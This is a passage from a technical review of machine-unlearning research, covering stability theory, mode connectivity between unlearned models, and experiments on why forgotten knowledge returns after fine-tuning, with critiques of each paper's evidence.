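With random batches, the factor varies from step to step. Suppose it is 0.2 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average factor is 0.85, but the average of its square is 1.145, so the mean squared displacement grows by 14.5% per step. Chang and Khanna call an update unstable if this mean square grows without limit. A typical run may still return to the minimum under an unstable update. Here, a step with factor 0.2 and a step with factor 1.5 together multiply the displacement by 0.3, so the displacement shrinks towards zero in most runs but becomes enormous in a few.

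### The linear-stability account

The general theory replaces the curvatures with Hessians. Let $H_{r,k}$ and $H_{f,k}$ be the Hessians of the retain and forget batches at step $k$, and let $\alpha$ be the weight given to forgetting. The update is

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta\left[(1-\alpha)H_{r,k}-\alpha H_{f,k}\right]w_k.$$

Chang and Khanna argue that stability depends on coherence, which is how closely the curvatures of different examples align. For a single data set in which example $i$ has Hessian $H_i$, the existing measure is

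$$S_{ij}=\lVert H_i^{1/2}H_j^{1/2}\rVert_F,\qquad \sigma=\frac{\lambda_{\max}(S)}{\max_i\lambda_{\max}(H_i)}.$$

The norm with subscript $F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is a matrix's largest eigenvalue, which for a Hessian is the loss's greatest curvature in any direction. Suppose each of $n$ examples curves the loss along a single direction, all equally strongly. Then $\sigma$ is 1 if these directions are all at right angles to each other and $n$ if they coincide.

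For unlearning, Chang and Khanna pair every retain example with every forget example, take a weighted average of the two Hessians in each pair, and compute $\sigma$ for the pairs. If $D$ is the average of these mixed Hessians and $B$ is the batch size, they prove that the update is unstable whenever

$$\lambda_{\max}(D)\;\ge\;\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\eta\,\big[\alpha\,q_f\,n_r+(1-\alpha)\,q_r\,n_f\big]},$$

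where $n_r$ and $n_f$ are the sizes of the retain and forget sets, $q_r=\sqrt{n_r/B-1}$ and $q_f=\sqrt{n_f/B-1}$. This is the stability frontier. Higher coherence raises the threshold, so the model resists unlearning, while larger steps lower it. Smaller batches are more random, which also tends to help the weights escape.

The condition covers only escape caused by this randomness. If every batch contains all the data, the threshold is infinite, but the weights can still escape when the forget curvature exceeds the retain curvature. Chang and Khanna prove that, below a similar threshold, the weights return for some possible set of Hessians. This does not guarantee that any particular model will resist unlearning.

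The theory also assumes that the loss is quadratic near the minimum and that every training example has zero gradient there. The second assumption is reasonable for a network that fits all its training labels. The quadratic approximation becomes less accurate as the weights move away from the minimum, so the theory is better suited to predicting whether the weights leave than where they end up.

Chang and Khanna argue that plain gradient ascent often stagnates because coherent forget examples slow its escape. In their own linear model, however, ascent without a retain term multiplies every displacement along a curved direction by more than 1, so it is unstable even when it is slow. This instability fits the collapse that researchers have seen in language models better than stagnation does.

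### Experiments on stability and memorisation

The best support for the frontier comes from a synthetic test. Chang and Khanna constructed Hessians for 50 retain and 50 forget examples, varied the coherence and batch size, and ran 1,000 updates. They counted a run as unstable if the displacement grew at least a thousandfold. The predicted frontier closely matched the observed one, especially for batches of ten or more. This confirms the mathematics for updates that satisfy its assumptions exactly, but does not test those assumptions on a real network.

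They also claim that memorisation makes unlearning easier. If a model fits random noise in each example, the examples' curvatures point in unrelated directions and coherence is low. Their proof concerns a small convolutional network whose inputs contain a shared signal and separate noise. It compares the ratio of two upper bounds when the signal is very weak and when it is very strong. The ratio is larger for a strong signal, but by a factor of at most two. The proof doesn't calculate the coherence itself, which need not follow this ratio.

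In experiments with this network, unlearning raised the forget loss most in largely the same settings where the network memorised its 50 training examples. A ResNet-18 was then trained on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of noise added to the images, and 10% of the training set was unlearned. After 450 steps, the average forget loss was 2.5 with the least noise, 2.9 with a medium amount and 5.6 with the most. The first two are too close to distinguish, given the variation between runs.

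Higher noise may have raised the forget loss for other reasons, since noisier images would also be harder for a retrained model to classify. The ResNet-18 results include neither a retrained model nor accuracy on the retain set. Guessing evenly among ten classes would give a loss of about 2.3, so a loss of 5.6 means the unlearned model was often confidently wrong.

### Escape from the minimum and forgetting

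Leaving the original minimum is not enough for forgetting. The weights may move in a direction that destroys everything the model knows, or they may only suppress the target, as in the cat classifier. Chang and Khanna use divergence as a substitute for forgetting, but it can't distinguish deletion from suppression or show whether further training would bring the knowledge back. They defend the choice by noting that earlier studies also rely on loss or distance in weight space, but those measures have the same limitations.

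A model does not always need to move away from where it started. Zhao and colleagues' original model scored 0.988 on the least memorised CIFAR-10 images without any unlearning, so if the aim is to remove the effect of those particular images, the unchanged model almost achieves it.

This helps reconcile the apparently opposite claims that memorisation makes unlearning harder and that it makes unlearning easier. The table gives Zhao and colleagues' results for NegGrad+, whose update has the same form as the one in the stability theory. The original model classified all the forget images correctly.

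| Memorisation | Forget accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, NegGrad+ | Drop from original | Gap from retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.7% | 98.3% | 1.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Medium | 73.6% | 88.1% | 11.9 points | 14.5 points |
| High | 23.4% | 48.4% | 51.6 points | 25.0 points |

Accuracy fell furthest on the most memorised images, as Chang and Khanna would predict, but unlearning them also left the largest gap from the retrained model. Memorised examples can therefore be easier to disturb but harder to unlearn completely. The evidence that they are easier to disturb is limited, because Zhao and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each forget set to match the retrained model. This tuning by itself favours small accuracy drops on images that retraining hardly affects.

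The two accounts mostly agree about entanglement. Both imply that unlearning is harder when forget and retain examples resemble each other, although one measures the resemblance in features and the other in curvature. They disagree about random labels. Chang and Khanna expect random labels to separate the forget set's gradients from the retain set's and so make unlearning easier. Zhao and colleagues found in their experiments that random labelling scored lowest of all methods on highly entangled images. They suggest that forcing a wrong label onto one image also changes the predictions for similar images in the retain set.

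Shared, unmemorised features resist unlearning, which matters more when the aim is to remove a whole concept. To forget cats altogether, a model has to lose features that it may also use for dogs. We do not know whether coherence predicts how difficult this is, or how coherence relates to CUD or to the loss barriers between models that other researchers use as a sign of difficulty. Computing all these measures for the same forget sets, with retrained models for comparison, would show which measures predict the same failures.

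## Paths between unlearned models

Curvature describes the loss close to a single model. To study the region between two models, researchers mix their weights to create a series of intermediate models and test each one. Two models are mode-connected if some path between them has no barrier, such as a rise in the loss. In *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, Cheng and Amiri (2026) use this idea to study whether different unlearning runs end in the same region of weight space, and what that implies about how the models forget. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng and Amiri, 2025) covers fewer benchmarks and differs in some of its results.

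### Linear and quadratic paths

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the weights of two unlearned models. A linear path mixes them in changing proportions:

$$\phi(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_1+t\,\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le1.$$

A weight that is 2 in the first model and 6 in the second is 3 at $t=0.25$. This takes no training. A quadratic path bends towards a third set of weights, the control point $\theta_{12}$. At each $t$, it mixes each endpoint with the control point and then mixes the two results:

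$$\phi(t)=(1-t)\big[(1-t)\,\theta_1+t\,\theta_{12}\big]+t\big[(1-t)\,\theta_{12}+t\,\theta_2\big].$$

The researcher keeps the two endpoints fixed and trains the control point to minimise the average loss along the curve.

A quadratic curve becomes a straight line when its control point lies exactly halfway between the endpoints, so a smooth quadratic path exists whenever a smooth linear one does. But for Bad-T, which imitates an untrained network, Cheng and Amiri (2025) found smooth linear paths and no good quadratic ones. Training had failed to find a good control point, so an unsuccessful search does not prove that two models are disconnected.

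### Two conditions and a barrier

In unlearning, a path has to satisfy one condition on the retain set and another on the forget set. For every $t$,

$$L(D_r;\phi(t))\le(1-t)\,L(D_r;\theta_1)+t\,L(D_r;\theta_2),$$

$$L(D_f;\phi(t))\ge(1-t)\,L(D_f;\theta_1)+t\,L(D_f;\theta_2).$$

Along the path, the retain loss must not rise above the weighted average of its values at the endpoints, and the forget loss must not fall below the weighted average of its own endpoint values. Two models that both remember the whole forget set can satisfy both conditions.

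To measure how far a path departs from smoothness, Cheng and Amiri use barriers. Let $f(t)$ be a score for which higher is worse, such as the percentage of forget questions that the model still answers. The maximum and mean barriers are

$$B_{\max}=\max_t f(t)-\max\{f(0),f(1)\},$$

$$B_{\text{mean}}=\int_0^1\max\big(f(t)-\max\{f(0),f(1)\},\,0\big)\,dt.$$

The table gives invented scores at five points on two paths.

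| Position $t$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 10 | 18 | 30 | 22 | 14 |
| Path B | 10 | 26 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

On path A, the worse endpoint scores 14 and the worst point 30, so the maximum barrier is 16. The scores exceed 14 by 0, 4, 16, 8 and 0, which gives a mean barrier of about 7. Path B has no barrier, because no point on it scores worse than its worse endpoint. But at $t=0.25$ the weighted average of the endpoints is 15 and the model scores 26, so path B would fail the forget condition if it were applied to this score. Requiring zero barrier is therefore weaker than requiring the conditions.

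### Barriers by size and training procedure

Cheng and Amiri used TOFU, MUSE, WMDP and three classification tasks: photographs in CIFAR-10, drug interactions in medical texts (DDI), and statements about pairs of images (NLVR2). The unlearning methods included gradient ascent, gradient difference, random labels, SalUn, Bad-T, NPO, SimNPO and RMU. They tested 16 evenly spaced points on each path. They calculated barriers only from forget-set scores, because retain-set scores hardly varied in most cases.

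On MUSE, paths between models that differed only in their random seeds were smooth. With NPO and SimNPO, the models along the path also forgot well and kept the knowledge they were meant to retain. With gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU, some of the smooth paths connected models that had unlearned poorly. Conversely, SalUn often gave no smooth path in the 2025 experiments, although Cheng and Amiri consider it generally effective.

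Some connectivity is expected because these endpoints all came from the same original model, whereas research on mode connectivity usually compares networks that started from different random weights.

Barriers became smaller as the forget set and the model grew. The table shows the maximum barrier, with the mean barrier in brackets.

| Forget set | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
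| 1% | 18.1 (4.1) | 9.6 (3.0) | 7.5 (2.8) |
| 5% | 8.2 (0.9) | 5.9 (0.8) | 3.0 (0.8) |
| 10% | 2.9 (0.3) | 1.7 (0.1) | 0.0 (0.0) |

Cheng and Amiri add that this smoothness came with poor unlearning. The barrier formula may partly explain this. If the worse endpoint still answers 95% of the forget questions, accuracy on those questions can rise by at most five percentage points along the path, so the barrier is small whatever the landscape looks like. Barriers are therefore comparable only between models that have forgotten about equally well.

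The training procedure also mattered. Curriculum learning presents examples in a deliberate order, such as from easy to hard, and second-order optimisation uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. Neither changes the unlearning loss, so only the path training takes through the loss landscape differs.

| Endpoints | Maximum barrier | Mean barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, different seeds | 3.0 | 1.2 |
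| Curriculum learning at both | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Second-order optimisation at both | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Curriculum learning at one | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Second-order optimisation at one | 8.1 | 1.8 |

Cheng and Amiri conclude that the models in the last two rows probably lie in disconnected basins (regions of low loss). This conclusion is too strong, because the barriers show only that the tested paths were rough, and another path might have been smooth. In their classification experiments with random labelling and SalUn, a quadratic path connected models trained with and without a curriculum, although the straight line between them had a barrier. The table also averages over tasks with different results. In 2025, Cheng and Amiri found that using second-order optimisation at both endpoints made barriers on TOFU more pronounced, whereas the averages above are lowest in that case.

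### Privacy leakage along a smooth path

Whether a path is smooth can depend on the metric. When Cheng and Amiri connected two RMU models on MUSE's news articles, verbatim recall, knowledge of the articles and retained knowledge hardly changed along the path, but MUSE's privacy score swung between −100 and +100. This score compares how well a membership inference attack works on the unlearned model and on a retrained one, and zero means that it works equally well on both. A strongly negative score means that the forget examples still look like training data, and a strongly positive score means that they look even less like training data than they do with the retrained model.

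Cheng and Amiri infer that some models on the path are very prone to leaks and others are much more robust. But models that score near −100 or +100 both reveal which examples were in the forget set, so any robust models must score near zero. The path probably contains some, because the score moves from −100 to +100 and must pass through zero, and small changes in the weights usually change the losses only slightly. Identifying them would require a retrained model.

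On the medical texts, forget-set accuracy was stable along a path between two Bad-T models, but retain-set and test-set accuracy varied substantially. Cheng and Amiri describe this as variation within one basin. But the path would violate their first condition if the retain loss rose above the average of its endpoint values. Whether two models count as connected therefore depends on which scores the researcher includes.

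### From the original model to the unlearned one

Cheng and Amiri also drew straight lines from the original model $\theta_0$ to an unlearned model $\theta_u$. Along much of each line, the intermediate models behaved almost like the original, then forgetting set in over a fairly small range of $t$. On MUSE, verbatim recall of the forget texts fell before the ability to answer questions about them. On TOFU, word overlap with the original answers improved earlier and more smoothly than forget quality. Cheng and Amiri describe the process as suppression followed by real unlearning.

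The order fits Li and colleagues' finding that NPO can make an exact sentence improbable while its paraphrases remain probable. But during training, the weights follow a curved path that may never come near the straight line, so the interpolation does not show what the model forgot first. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) calls the straight line a crude measure of the landscape, and reports cases that support common intuitions about its shape and others that contradict them. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) describes how, even in ordinary training, the loss often falls steadily along the line from the initial to the final weights, although the real training path is more complicated.

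The way the scores are calculated could also produce the observed order. Suppose a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, and a small change in the weights lowers this to 0.90. The probability of reciting a 50-token passage exactly falls from about 61% to 0.5%, while the probability of giving a correct two-token answer falls only from 98% to 81%. Verbatim recall would therefore drop first even if the change weakened every token equally. MUSE's score gives credit for partial overlap, which reduces the effect, but one wrong word can still cause the model to get the rest of a passage wrong.

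Forget quality is a $p$-value, so it can stay near zero while the two distributions being compared gradually approach each other, then rise quickly once the test no longer separates them. A sudden improvement in forget quality may therefore reflect a steady change in the model.

The second stage is not evidence of deletion either. Both kinds of score depend on the model's outputs, so the model could suppress verbatim recall first and other forms of the knowledge later. Repeating the interpolation with a retrained model as the endpoint would show whether the order is related to unlearning. Saving checkpoints during training would show whether the same order occurs in practice.

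### Linear connectivity as a sign of shared mechanisms

In another experiment, Cheng and Amiri followed straight lines between the weights of unlearned and retrained models. For most methods, forgetting scores had barriers along the line, even when the two endpoints were about equally useful. On TOFU, only NPO connected smoothly to the retrained model. They conclude that NPO works by a mechanism similar to retraining, while most methods work by different ones.

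The premise comes from *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023), a study of image classifiers. It defines two models as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' predictions unchanged. For example, a model that recognises animals by their shape is not mechanistically similar to one that relies on the background, because changing the background affects only the second model's predictions.

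To create models with known mechanisms, Lubana and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with an added box whose position indicated the class. The networks learned to rely on the box, and the researchers then fine-tuned them on images without it. With small or medium learning rates, a network usually stayed linearly connected to its starting point and still relied on the box. Even after fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images, one network still gave the answer indicated by the box for 83% of images when the researchers replaced their content. A large learning rate produced a loss barrier between the network and its starting point, and the network then responded differently to changes in the box.

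From such results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that models without a linear connection must use different mechanisms. Cheng and Amiri cite them for the converse, that linearly connected models share mechanisms. However, Lubana and colleagues state that their claims do not rule out a linear connection between models with different mechanisms, although they consider such cases mainly theoretical.

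The negative results for most unlearning methods therefore have better support than the positive result for NPO. Even the negative results need a qualification, because a barrier can appear between two networks that compute the same function but have their neurons in a different order. If one network's first neuron detects fur and its second detects wheels, and the other network has them reversed, the model halfway between them has two neurons that each respond weakly to both. Lubana and colleagues allow for such reorderings before they infer anything from a barrier. Reordering is less of a concern on TOFU, where the retrained and unlearned models descend from the same base model.

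The results for pairs of unlearning methods give another reason for caution. On MUSE's Harry Potter books, the gradient ascent model connected smoothly to the models from every other method, as measured by forget-set scores, and Cheng and Amiri infer that all methods handle the forget set by similar mechanisms. But they found that NPO and SimNPO differed from each other in forget knowledge. If both share a mechanism with gradient ascent, they should share it with each other. A simpler explanation is that gradient ascent collapses the model, which keeps forget scores low over much of the path, whichever method produced the other endpoint.

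The line between the NPO model and the retrained model may be smooth because their weights are close together. NPO's gradient fades as the model forgets, so the weights may stay close to the original model and hence to a retrained model that started from the same base. Comparing barriers across methods that moved the weights equally far would help separate the effect of distance from that of mechanism. Patching experiments would test the mechanism more directly, and by the Unlearning Depth Score, NPO left more of the knowledge recoverable than several other methods.

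### Barriers as a measure of difficulty

Cheng and Amiri suggest that a rough path indicates that the forget set is hard to unlearn. They tested this on the easy and hard splits of TOFU that the circuit-guided difficulty score had selected. The maximum barrier was 10.3 for the easy split, 18.1 for the default forget set and 18.5 for the hard split. The mean barrier was 4.1 for the default set and 6.3 for the hard split, and they report that it was lower for the easy split than for the hard one.

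This is one comparison between two splits, and the maximum barrier doesn't match the measured difficulty very well. In the study that introduced the splits, the hard set was much harder to forget than the default set, and the easy set was only slightly easier. The maximum barrier instead differs greatly between the easy and default sets and hardly at all between the default and hard sets. The comparison would also require all three sets to be the same size, since enlarging the forget set from 1% to 10% reduced the maximum barrier in the smallest model from 18.1 to 2.9.

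The effect of size is an even greater problem for the proposal. Cheng and Amiri say that removing more knowledge from larger models is harder, yet the barriers were smallest in these cases. If barriers measured difficulty, removing 10% of the data from the 8-billion-parameter model would have been the easiest of the nine tasks in the table. Barriers might still help to rank forget sets of equal size within one model, provided the endpoints have forgotten equally well. Testing this would require many splits and a measure of difficulty based on retrained models.

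### Choosing and averaging models along a path

Paths can also serve as an unlearning method. *Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* draws a quadratic path from the original model to one that an existing method has already unlearned. It trains the control point with the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(D_r;\phi(t))-\beta\,L(D_f;\phi(t))\big],$$

picking a random $t$ for each batch. The developer then selects a model from the path, with more forgetting or more utility as needed, and does not have to train again to change the balance.

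The method can also adjust the forgetting weight $\beta$ during training. When it removes random examples, its target for accuracy on the forget set is the original model's accuracy on validation images, which were not used to train that model. Before accuracy reaches this target, $\beta$ is 0.1 if performance is worsening more on the retain set than on the forget set, and 0.5 otherwise. Once accuracy reaches the target, $\beta$ becomes zero and gradient ascent stops. This stopping rule doesn't require a retrained model, but the target is approximate because a forget set can be easier or harder than the validation images.

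The paper argues that a path is useful because different forget examples are best unlearned at different stopping points. It calculates that with ten training epochs and 100 forget examples, a developer would need about $3\times10^{99}$ models for a 95% chance that one of them suits every example. The formula appears to treat the best stopping points as independent and equally likely to fall in any epoch, but similar examples probably have similar best stopping points. A path also contains infinitely many models, but the developer still has to deploy one, which may suit some examples better than others.

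Cheng and Amiri average models instead of choosing one. They take three evenly spaced models from the path and average their weights with those of the two endpoints. On a quadratic path with $t=0.25$, 0.5 and 0.75, this gives

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=0.375\,\theta_1+0.25\,\theta_{12}+0.375\,\theta_2.$$

The averaged model lies halfway between the middle of the curve and the middle of the straight line, so it is usually not on the path. It needs to be tested separately, because tests of points on the path can't show that it works.

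On WMDP, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 63.7% before unlearning to 24.1% with NPO and 21.5% with averaging. Cheng and Amiri present the lower score as better unlearning, but NPO had already reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. A score below that could mean that the averaged model avoids correct answers, which would require some trace of the knowledge. They also report no figure for general ability in this comparison.

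The relearning test is more relevant. After making the models unlearn WMDP's cybersecurity questions, Cheng and Amiri fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text. NPO's forgetting quickly deteriorated, while the averaged model kept much more of it. They attribute this to a smoother loss landscape, in line with research on sharpness-aware training. But the averaged model combines at least two unlearning runs and possibly a trained control point, so it may also have benefited from more total unlearning. A single NPO run with the same total computation would be a fairer comparison.

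A barrier between the unlearned model and the original may even be desirable for resisting relearning. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) found that, in image classifiers, the distance and linear connectivity between these two models predict how well forgetting withstands further training. One of the methods it tested adapts a loss from Lubana and colleagues that is designed to create a barrier on the straight line back to the starting model.

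## Why forgotten knowledge returns after further training

Unlearning moves a model's weights from their original setting $\theta_0$ to $\theta_u$, and further training then moves them by $\delta$. Whether the forgotten knowledge returns at $\theta_u+\delta$ could depend on how steep the loss is around $\theta_u$ (its sharpness), how far unlearning moved the weights, which weights it moved, what the hidden layers still encode, or what data the further training uses. Researchers have run experiments that vary the sharpness, the distance, the choice of weights and the data. The evidence from hidden representations is mostly correlational, apart from the feature repairs by Dolgova and colleagues.

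### Recovery without the forget set

Siddiqui and colleagues give unusually clear evidence that a model can keep information about examples it was made to forget. They made a ResNet-18 forget 500 untypical aeroplane photographs from CIFAR-10. A model retrained without these photographs classified slightly less than half of them correctly, and several unlearning methods, including SCRUB and random labelling, brought the original model's accuracy on them down to about the same level. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised the unlearned models' accuracy on the photographs to nearly 100%, but hardly changed the retrained model's accuracy.

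The retain set contained none of the forgotten photographs, so the information must have come from the unlearned weights. The same recovery occurred when the forget set came from all ten classes, which rules out a general shift towards answering "aeroplane" as the explanation.

### Sharpness-aware unlearning

One explanation is that unlearning leaves the model where a small change to its weights is enough to undo the forgetting. In a model with a single weight, moving that weight slightly away from a minimum raises the loss by about half the curvature times the square of the change. A change of 0.3 therefore raises the loss by 0.09 if the curvature is 2, and by 0.9 if it is 20.

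Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, therefore adapted sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss. Fan is also the lead author of SalUn. Let $L_{\text{forget}}$ be an unlearning loss such as NPO's, which is low when the model has forgotten. The developer minimises its worst value within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

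$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_{\mathrm{RT}}(\theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximum plays the part of someone who retrains the model to undo the forgetting. Finding it exactly would be too slow, so SAM treats the loss as a straight slope and takes one step uphill:

$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\rVert},\qquad L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta^*)\approx L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\rho\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\rVert.$$

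The method then computes the forget gradient at $\theta+\delta^*$ and uses it to update $\theta$. The approximation shows that SAM in effect penalises a steep slope. Minimising this penalty would also involve a Hessian term, which practical versions leave out.

Fan and colleagues compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing the loss. Random smoothing averages the loss over random displacements, two other methods penalize the gradient or the curvature, and weight averaging combines checkpoints from the training run. They made Zephyr-7B forget the biosecurity part of WMDP, then fine-tuned it on a few of the examples it was meant to forget. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP questions, where guessing would score 25%, and accuracy on MMLU before relearning.

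| Method | MMLU | WMDP after unlearning | After 20 examples | After 60 examples | After 20 examples, three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| Random smoothing | 41% | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| Curvature penalty | 43% | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| Gradient penalty | 45% | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| Weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% |

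Every smoothing method slowed the recovery, and SAM slowed it most. SAM also helped when the fine-tuning data were news articles, school mathematics or film reviews instead of forget examples. But in this test SAM delayed relearning more than it prevented it. After 60 forget examples, the model trained with SAM had regained 29 percentage points, compared with 37 for plain NPO.

Forgotten knowledge may return after unlearning with SAM because the region SAM protects is small. Fan and colleagues set the region's radius, $\rho$, to 0.01. A radius of 0.001 gave little protection, and 0.1 interfered with unlearning. In a later study of smaller Llama models, NPO moved the weights a distance of 0.7 to 1.5. If relearning moves them a similar distance, they soon leave the region in which SAM kept the loss low.

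The experiment changes the training method, but it doesn't prove that flatness caused the improvement. The main evidence of flatness is plots of the loss along two random directions. In a model with billions of weights, random directions are almost certainly unrelated to the direction in which relearning moves the weights.

SAM also protected the model against adversarial prompts, which considerably reduced forgetting under plain NPO. Prompts don't change the weights, so flatness in weight space doesn't directly explain this protection. Fan and colleagues found that plain NPO had barely changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, whereas the smoothed versions had changed them. SAM may therefore have made the forgetting more thorough as well as more stable.

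Sharpness also depends on how the weights are scaled. Many networks use the ReLU function, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant term by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes. But it reduces the curvature along the incoming weights by a factor of 100, raises it along the outgoing weights by the same factor, and changes the distances between models. Comparisons of sharpness or distance are safest between models that come from the same original and have weights of similar size, as in the table above.

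### Sharpness on the forget set

Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They studied unlearning in image classifiers, using a form of gradient difference that weights the retain loss by $\alpha$ and the forget loss by $1-\alpha$.

The theory concerns a small convolutional network, like the one in Chang and Khanna's proof, that memorises an image by fitting its noise. In ordinary training, SAM suppresses this memorisation because its uphill step pushes a neuron's response to the noise below zero, where a ReLU neuron is inactive and learns nothing.

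Gradient difference reverses the sign of the forget loss, which also reverses SAM's uphill step for forget images. The step then strengthens the neuron's response to the noise, so the neuron stays active. Tang and Khanna prove that SAM therefore fits the noise of the forget images almost as much as ordinary gradient descent does, while still suppressing the noise of the retain images. In their analysis, SAM helps by preserving retained knowledge with a smaller $\alpha$, which leaves more weight for forgetting.

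They also argue that fitting the forget images closely can help remove them. Their method, Sharp MinMax, splits the model into two parts. One learns the retain set with SAM, and the other maximises sharpness on the forget set. They report that it outperformed the other methods they tested on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, especially for highly memorised images.

Tang and Khanna want to remove the effect of particular images without harming the others, and they emphasise forgetting, retained accuracy and membership inference, whereas Fan and colleagues want the forgetting to survive changes to the weights. If sharpness makes relearning easy, a model unlearned with Sharp MinMax should recover the forgotten images quickly. Fine-tuning such a model on the retain set alone, as Siddiqui and colleagues did with other methods, would test this prediction.

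### Local learning coefficients

Curvature describes how steep the loss is, whereas a local learning coefficient describes how many ways the weights can move without raising it. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. For small $\varepsilon$, and leaving aside logarithmic factors,

$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda},$$

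where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. For the loss $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the region is a disc with area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is only $w_1^2$, the second weight can move freely within the neighbourhood and $\lambda=\tfrac12$. A minimum with curvature 20 has the same coefficient as one with curvature 2, because steepness changes the size of the region but not the exponent. For the same reason, rescaling the weights leaves the exact coefficient unchanged, although estimates from a real network may still vary.

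*The Geometry of Forgetting*, a 2025 workshop paper by Muhamed and Smith, proposed evaluating unlearning with refined versions of this coefficient, which researchers can compute for individual layers. They tested gradient ascent, RMU and NPO on small language models trained on simple stories. Each method changed the layers' coefficients differently, and the changes correlated with broader properties of the unlearned models. Muhamed and Smith could also identify the layer where RMU acts from the coefficients, which is a useful check on the coefficients because researchers choose that layer themselves. These results do not show that the coefficient determines how easily knowledge returns. Testing this would require changing the coefficient while keeping the amount of forgetting the same.

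### Distance from the original model

Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that unlearned models relearn forgotten knowledge because their weights remain too close to the original model's. They measured the Euclidean distance $\lVert\theta_u-\theta_0\rVert$ between the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ and the original weights $\theta_0$. SCRUB, random labelling and circuit breakers (which push hidden states for forget images away from the original model's) moved the weights only a little, and all three were vulnerable to relearning. Fine-tuning on the retain set with a penalty on large weights moved them further and resisted relearning better.

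Two new methods deliberately increase the distance between the weights of the unlearned model and those of the original. Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. In a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights, this noise moves the weights a distance of about $0.02\times\sqrt{11.2\text{ million}}\approx67$. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while directly maximising the distance from the original model. Both methods resisted relearning much better than existing ones, but lost some test accuracy.

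The third new method, adapted from Lubana and colleagues, created a loss barrier, but the distance stayed fairly small and the method resisted relearning less well than the other two. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that distance is a more reliable predictor than linear connectivity.

These interventions support the distance account, but they change more than distance. Strong noise destroys part of what the network learned, and fine-tuning on the retain set then rebuilds it over 100 epochs, a third as many as in the original training. This resembles partial retraining, which would by itself remove traces of the forget set. However, Siddiqui and colleagues report an advantage after a single epoch, so a long rebuilding phase can't be the whole explanation.

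*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a similar intervention for a different reason. Its method repeatedly mixes the current weights with newly drawn random ones, which shrinks the weights and adds noise. The paper argues that weights near a random starting point are less well conditioned, meaning that training progresses quickly in some directions and slowly in others, so relearning takes longer. But a badly conditioned network would be slow to learn anything, so the delay is evidence of removal only if the model learns new material at a normal speed.

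### Which weights the update changes

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, argue that whether forgotten knowledge returns depends mainly on which weights unlearning has moved. In a linear layer, the gradient at the weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$, contains the activation $x_j$ as a factor. If retain data never activate input $j$, fine-tuning on these data cannot change that weight, so an unlearning update there survives.

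They therefore score how important each weight is to the forget set relative to the retain set, and the reverse. With $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ for the size of input $j$'s activations on the two sets, and a small constant left out of each denominator,

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r},\qquad R_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f}.$$

A weight of 0.5 whose input has size 6 on forget text and 2 on retain text gets scores of 1.5 and 0.17. If $D$ lists the squared change of every weight, the Forget–Retain Alignment Gap is

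$$\mathrm{FRAG}=\cos(F,D)-\cos(R,D).$$

It is high when unlearning changed mainly the weights that matter to the forget set. Chen and colleagues also based a method on this principle, Forget–Retain Pruning (FRP), which sets such weights to zero.

Unlearned Llama models were tested on TOFU by fine-tuning them on retain data, forget data or both. The table gives averages for the 1-billion-parameter model. Recovery is the rise in extraction strength during fine-tuning. Selective pruning is an earlier method that removes whole neurons.

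| Method | Distance | FRAG | Recovery | Utility after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.193 | 0.199 |
| Gradient difference | 0.6 | 0.003 | 0.198 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.7 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.420 | 0.561 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.079 | 0.486 |
| FRP | 81.4 | 3.020 | 0.058 | 0.494 |

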